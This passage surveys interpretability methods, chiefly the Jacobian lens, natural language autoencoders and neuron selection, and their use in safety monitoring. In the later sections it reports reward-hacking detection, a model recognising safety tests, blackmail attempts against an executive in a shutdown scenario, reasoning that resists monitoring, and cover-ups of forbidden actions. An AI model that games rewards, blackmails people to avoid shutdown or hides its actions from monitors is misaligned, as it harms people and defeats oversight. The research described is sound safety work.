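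Linsefors's most direct evidence comes from parameter decomposition, a method developed at Goodfire and used in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It takes its units from the weights instead of the activations. A weight matrix $W$ becomes a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_{c} p_c\,q_c^\top,$$

where $q_c$ determines what piece $c$ responds to in its input and $p_c$ what it adds to the output. Training looks for pieces that add up to the original matrix and of which the model needs as few as possible on any one input. To test whether a piece is unnecessary for an input, the method removes all or part of it and checks that the output stays the same. A piece that no input needs is dead, and the others are alive.

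A single neuron's input weights form such a piece, whose $p_c$ is 1 for that neuron and 0 for all others. But a piece can involve many neurons or several attention heads, so the method can be used without assuming that the architecture's divisions are the right ones. Because the pieces must add up to the real weights, the method is also less able than an autoencoder to introduce things that the network never contained.

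According to Linsefors, the method found fewer live pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons. One would expect more pieces than neurons if each MLP contained many more mechanisms than neurons. The count alone is not conclusive, because it could reflect the shape of the input matrix. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's input matrix has 3,072 rows but takes only 768 numbers as input, so 768 pieces are always enough to rebuild it. The result still gives Linsefors some support, because the method is also designed to use few pieces on each input, which should favor many specialized pieces over a few general ones if the network contained them.

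Not everyone accepts that neurons are free of superposition. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still begin from the view that a neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. But their main concern would remain if Linsefors were right. The direct effect of neuron $i$ on a neuron $j$ in a later layer depends on how well the vector that $i$ writes matches the one that $j$ reads:

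$$V_{ji} = r_j \cdot w_i.$$

Such a connection is called a virtual weight because the network doesn't store it as a separate number. In a crowded stream, many virtual weights are accidental. GPT-2 small has 33,792 neurons after its first layer. If all the directions were random, about 190 of these neurons would have an absolute cosine above 0.1 with any given first-layer neuron, even though none of the connections served a purpose.

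Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. Such a weight can be strong even between two units that are never active on the same text. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that many virtual weights between learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. To study interference weights in a case where a complete account is possible, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps. A researcher who follows connections from one readable neuron to the next needs a test of this kind, because they cannot tell from the weights alone which connections the model uses.

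## Reading a whole layer's activity at once

Following connections from neuron to neuron takes a lot of work, and many of the connections may serve no purpose. Someone who only wants to know what a model is working on at a given moment can instead read the whole residual stream vector at one token position. Tools for this take the full vector and return something simpler, such as a list of words, a paragraph, a score, or a direction for steering the model. They reveal little about how earlier layers produced the vector.

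A probe, the simplest of these tools, returns a score. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect when a model is cheating on a task to earn a reward, and are efficient enough to run in real time. But a flexible probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use. Probes can also detect only what their labels define, so a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for needs a tool with more open-ended output.

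### The Jacobian lens

An older tool, the logit lens, ranks tokens by multiplying the residual stream at a middle layer by the matrix that normally converts the final layer's vector into a score for every token. This works fairly well in late layers but badly in early ones, because it relies on directions having the same meaning at every layer.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced this assumption with a measurement. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is the tool that Shone and Dunlap used to interpret what neurons write. It takes four steps:

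1. Run the model on a prompt and choose a layer $\ell$ and a token position $t$.
2. Calculate how a very small change to the stream there would change the final layer's stream, at the same position and at each later one. The answer for each pair of positions is a matrix called a Jacobian. In GPT-2 small it would have 768 rows and 768 columns.
3. Average these matrices over all the pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts.
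4. Multiply the activation by the average matrix, normalize the result, and multiply by the output vocabulary matrix $W_U$.

In symbols, the average matrix and the readout are

$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

For the $i$-th of $N$ pairs of positions, $x_i$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y_i$ is the residual stream at the final layer. $h$ is the activation to interpret, and the softmax turns scores into probabilities. If $J_\ell$ is the identity, this method is the logit lens.

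The most important step is averaging the effect across prompts. Suppose a change of 0.01 along some direction raises the score of "Spanish" by 0.02 in one prompt, by 0.04 in another, and not at all in a third. The average effect is 2 per unit of change, so "Spanish" will rank high for activations that extend far in that direction. An effect that occurs in only one prompt out of 1,000 barely changes the average. A high-ranking word is therefore one that the activation would tend to make the model produce at some point in a typical context, even if the model never produces it in the current one.

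The method needs no labels. An alternative, the tuned lens, trains a matrix for each layer to predict the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer, as one would expect, since it is trained only to predict that answer.

On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens recovers the steps of the calculation in Claude Opus 4.5. The number 21 reaches the top of the ranking roughly 70% of the way through the layers, followed by 42 and then, only in the last few layers, by 49.

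### Swapping one unspoken word for another

A plausible ranking could still consist of words that play no part in the computation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested the readouts by intervention. Each token has its own direction in the residual stream, which is one row of $W_U J_\ell$. To swap "spider" for "ant", they put the two directions $v_s$ and $v_t$ into a matrix $V$, calculated the activation's coordinates $c$ along them, and exchanged the two coordinates:

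$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{\dagger} h.$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ swaps the entries of $c$. If the coordinates are 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the patch adds $-4v_s + 4v_t$ and changes nothing outside the plane spanned by these two directions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". After the swap it answers "6", though neither animal appears in the prompt. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping that step for a random alternative from the same category made the matching answer the model's first choice in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

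The direction for "spider" might contain a little of "8". The swap would then change the answer directly and show nothing about intermediate steps. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap took effect. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has an answer.

The same swap can also affect several computations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred when the original word was only weakly present in the readout.

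A word can appear in the readout without the model using it for the task at hand. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish that never mentioned the language. When the model was asked for a famous author in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in its activity changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap, even though "Spanish" was just as visible in the readout during that task.

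In the other experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke its own lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked it for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model must have had some measure of length in both cases, so a word's absence from the readout doesn't show that the information is missing from the layer.

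Gurnee and colleagues found the same division across a range of tasks. They removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. In the most severe version, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging a text's sentiment hardly changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

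### How much of a layer the lens leaves out

A vocabulary has far more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens directions could reproduce almost any activation in many ways. To measure how much the lens captures, Gurnee and colleagues therefore allowed only a few directions at once, with no negative weights. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space. In the middle and later layers, about 25 directions were typically active above chance level. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens revealed almost nothing meaningful.

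So at least 90% of the variance is outside the lens, but variance is a poor measure of importance, as it was in AlexNet. Gurnee and colleagues tested how much the remainder matters by splitting the model's representation of a concept into a J-space part, which held only 6 to 7% of the variance, and the rest. They asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it, then swapped in a different item using one part or the other, at equal strength. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space part and in 5% when they swapped the rest.

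This result follows partly from the method, since the lens selects directions for their average effect on output words. Testing both parts at equal strength also favors the smaller one. It has 6.5% of the variance, so its length is only about a quarter of the vector's (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), and making the two parts equal enlarges it roughly fourfold relative to the other. The experiment shows which part has more effect per unit of length, and the gap would probably be smaller at their normal sizes.

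The corresponding test on unspoken intermediate steps is more convincing, because the swapped word is not the answer. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their normal values to keep the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

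They also compared J-lens directions with the output vectors of single neurons. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, but it amplified neurons' output vectors no more than random ones. This favors the readout over the neuron as a unit of analysis, but only by the standard of broad influence. The test applied each direction on its own and measured only the next MLP's response, so it could miss a neuron that matters to a few particular neurons several layers later.

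Some sparse autoencoder directions were amplified even more than the J-lens directions in part of the model. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens only approximates the directions the model uses. One limitation is that each J-lens direction stands for a single token, while many concepts need several tokens to express.

Another problem is that the average can be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions have very noisy gradients, which the original lens weights the same as any others. Their J++ lens sorts a layer's activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each, and learns how to weight them, which mostly means discarding the bad clusters. The result is still one matrix per layer. In their tests, which they present as preliminary, it recovered intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens. A readout therefore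 depends on how the lens is built as well as on the model.

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* considers the lens an important advance whether or not the analogy holds. It grants that the theory led to useful predictions but warns against reading too much into explanations made after the results.

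### Translating activations into sentences

A list of single words is ambiguous. For example, "fake" could refer to a forged document in the prompt or to the prompt itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe an activation in full sentences.

The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in the place of a word's embedding and writes a description $z$ of a few paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimizes the squared distance between the two vectors:

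$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\Big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\Big],$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

Nobody has to specify what an activation means, but the verbalizer needs some initial training. Without it, the verbalizer produces nonsense, because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text up to each activation. This explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and the main training raised that to 60 to 80%.

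That is far more than the J-lens's 10%, but the comparison overstates how much information the text itself carries. The reconstructor is most of a large language model, so it can fill in a great deal from a hint. For example, it can predict much of what the activation should contain from the description "a limerick about a rabbit".

A different approach is to train a model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about activations. Training requires questions whose answers researchers already know, for example because the answer is in the text that produced the activation. That limits the training data, and the oracle has to generalize from it to questions whose answers nobody can check.

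### Checking a description

The two copies could achieve good reconstruction with a private code that people can't understand, in which word order or punctuation carries the information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

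False statements are a bigger problem. The verbalizer often invents details, such as a quotation that does not occur in the prompt. Statements are more often true when they describe a text's general theme rather than specifics, or when they recur at several neighboring tokens. Deleting a true statement tends to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to show whether a particular statement is true. All these checks concern the prompt, which anyone can read. There is no comparable record for checking statements about what the model is about to do or why.

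Researchers can test some of those statements by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Claims that the user's first language was Russian appeared repeatedly in the descriptions, well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

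Researchers can also edit a description and use the difference between the two reconstructions as a steering vector. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", editing the description to mention a mouse changed the rhyme about half the time. The word "mouse" in the description might have made "mouse" a more likely output, so another experiment avoided naming the outcome. There, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led to more odd answers than steering with a random vector did.

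Auditing is a more practical test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a game in which an AI auditor had to discover a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. Auditors given the descriptions but not the training data succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts. Auditors without the descriptions succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

Anthropic also used them to look for signs that a model recognizes a safety test without mentioning it. Such signs appeared in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers took 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any one token indicated that the model was aware of a test. This rule is so lenient that if 1% of descriptions were independent false alarms, it would count $1 - 0.99^{50}$,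 or 39%, of transcripts by chance. The low figure for ordinary conversations shows that false alarms are much rarer than 1% on everyday text, but they could be more common on text that resembles an exam.

A description may contain the verbalizer's conclusion rather than the model's. The verbalizer is as capable as the model it describes, so if an activation encodes only "coding problem in a standard format", the verbalizer might infer "benchmark" by itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that more realistic prompts lowered the measured awareness, as they should, but this would happen whether the model or the verbalizer drew the conclusion.

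Gurnee and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a different model, Sonnet 4.5. In a simulated scenario, the model could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The researchers removed the J-lens directions for 28 tokens, such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark". The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 responses. So the model did represent the scenario as artificial, and this had some effect on its behavior. In the other 167 responses it still did not attempt blackmail, often on ethical grounds.

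### Selected neurons against trained tools

Shone and Dunlap compared how well neurons and trained tools detect harmful text and steer a model. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automatic descriptions of those passages, and J-lens readouts of what the neuron writes.

Trained classifiers usually detected harmful text better than the selected neurons did. The two work similarly, since a linear classifier computes a weighted sum of all the coordinates in a layer and a neuron starts from one or two such sums. But the classifier learns its weights from examples of the category the researcher cares about, while the neuron's weights come from whatever helped the model predict text, so the classifier usually does better when good labels exist. When they don't, as with a new kind of misuse, the neuron is available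 immediately.

Neurons steered about as well as trained methods, likely in part because later layers already respond to a neuron's output vector in ordinary use, so there is less to gain from training a new one.

| Tool | What it returns | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | a score, or a direction for steering | descriptions of the neurons, but no labels or training |
| Trained classifier | a score | labeled examples and a short training run |
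| Trained steering vector | a direction | examples of the desired behavior and training |
| Jacobian lens | a ranking of single tokens | gradients from 1,000 prompts, but no labels |
| Natural language autoencoder | a few paragraphs | training two copies of the model, then hundreds of generated tokens per activation |

To describe a model's neurons, researchers have to run the model on a large collection of text and have another model write the descriptions. They can then reuse those descriptions for any number of categories, whereas a classifier needs new labels for each one. Anthropic considers natural language autoencoders too computationally intensive to run on every token of a long transcript, whereas a J-lens readout takes only two matrix multiplications once the matrix has been computed.

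The practical choice therefore depends on how often someone needs the answer. A company that wants to screen every conversation for one known kind of harm can justify the effort of labeling examples once. An auditor with a single strange transcript and no hypothesis may prefer the paragraphs.

### When strength changes a direction's meaning

Researchers who use steering vectors, classifiers or the J-lens treat a direction as having one meaning. Hewitt trained a single vector to steer a model for four tasks at four strengths, which challenges this assumption.

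A few neurons are enough to see how one direction can do different things at different strengths. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of a steering vector, and let three neurons in a later layer respond to it at different thresholds. Their combined output could be

$$f(\alpha) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha - 2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha - 3).$$

This is 0 at strength 1, rises to 1 at strength 2, and is 0 again from strength 3 onward. Three more neurons with higher thresholds could respond only between strengths 3 and 5 and produce a different behavior. The J-lens might miss both behaviors, since it measures the effect of very small changes, and the output does not change near $\alpha = 0$.

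Hewitt argues that vectors found by training are no less natural than directions from sparse autoencoders or from the difference between two averages. Trained steering vectors also work better in practice. Anyone who objects that trained vectors are unnatural would need a definition of "natural" that excludes the counterexamples, and Hewitt accepts that one may exist.

This demand is fair, and one could partly meet it by checking whether a direction reaches the same strengths when the model reads ordinary text. If Hewitt's four strengths all lie outside that range, the vector is better evidence of what one can force a model to do than of how it represents concepts. The J-lens swaps offer some evidence on the other side. Doubling their strength produced more of the intended answers, 101 instead of 76, so those directions mostly kept their meaning over at least that range.

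Hewitt does not deny that some directions behave simply in some contexts, but advises researchers to expect any intervention on a network to have complicated effects, and to judge a tool by rigorous tests of what it does. For a steering vector, that means testing it at the strength people will use and checking for effects on unrelated tasks.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the team now focuses on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation has proved hard to achieve, while translating activations into text is turning out to be feasible.

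One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing any. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning internally, monitors have to read activations.

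Another reason to read a whole layer at once is to investigate misbehavior in actual use. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computer systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such an incident want to know what the model was representing when it acted and what in the context led to its decision. They can get a first answer by reading the layer's activity at the relevant tokens, without tracing every neuron that contributed.

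Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress by experiment.

Anthropic's production monitors build on tools that translate activations into text, but the team warns that these tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The invented details in the descriptions support that caution, because a monitor would mostly be needed for claims about a model's intentions, which nobody can check against the transcript.
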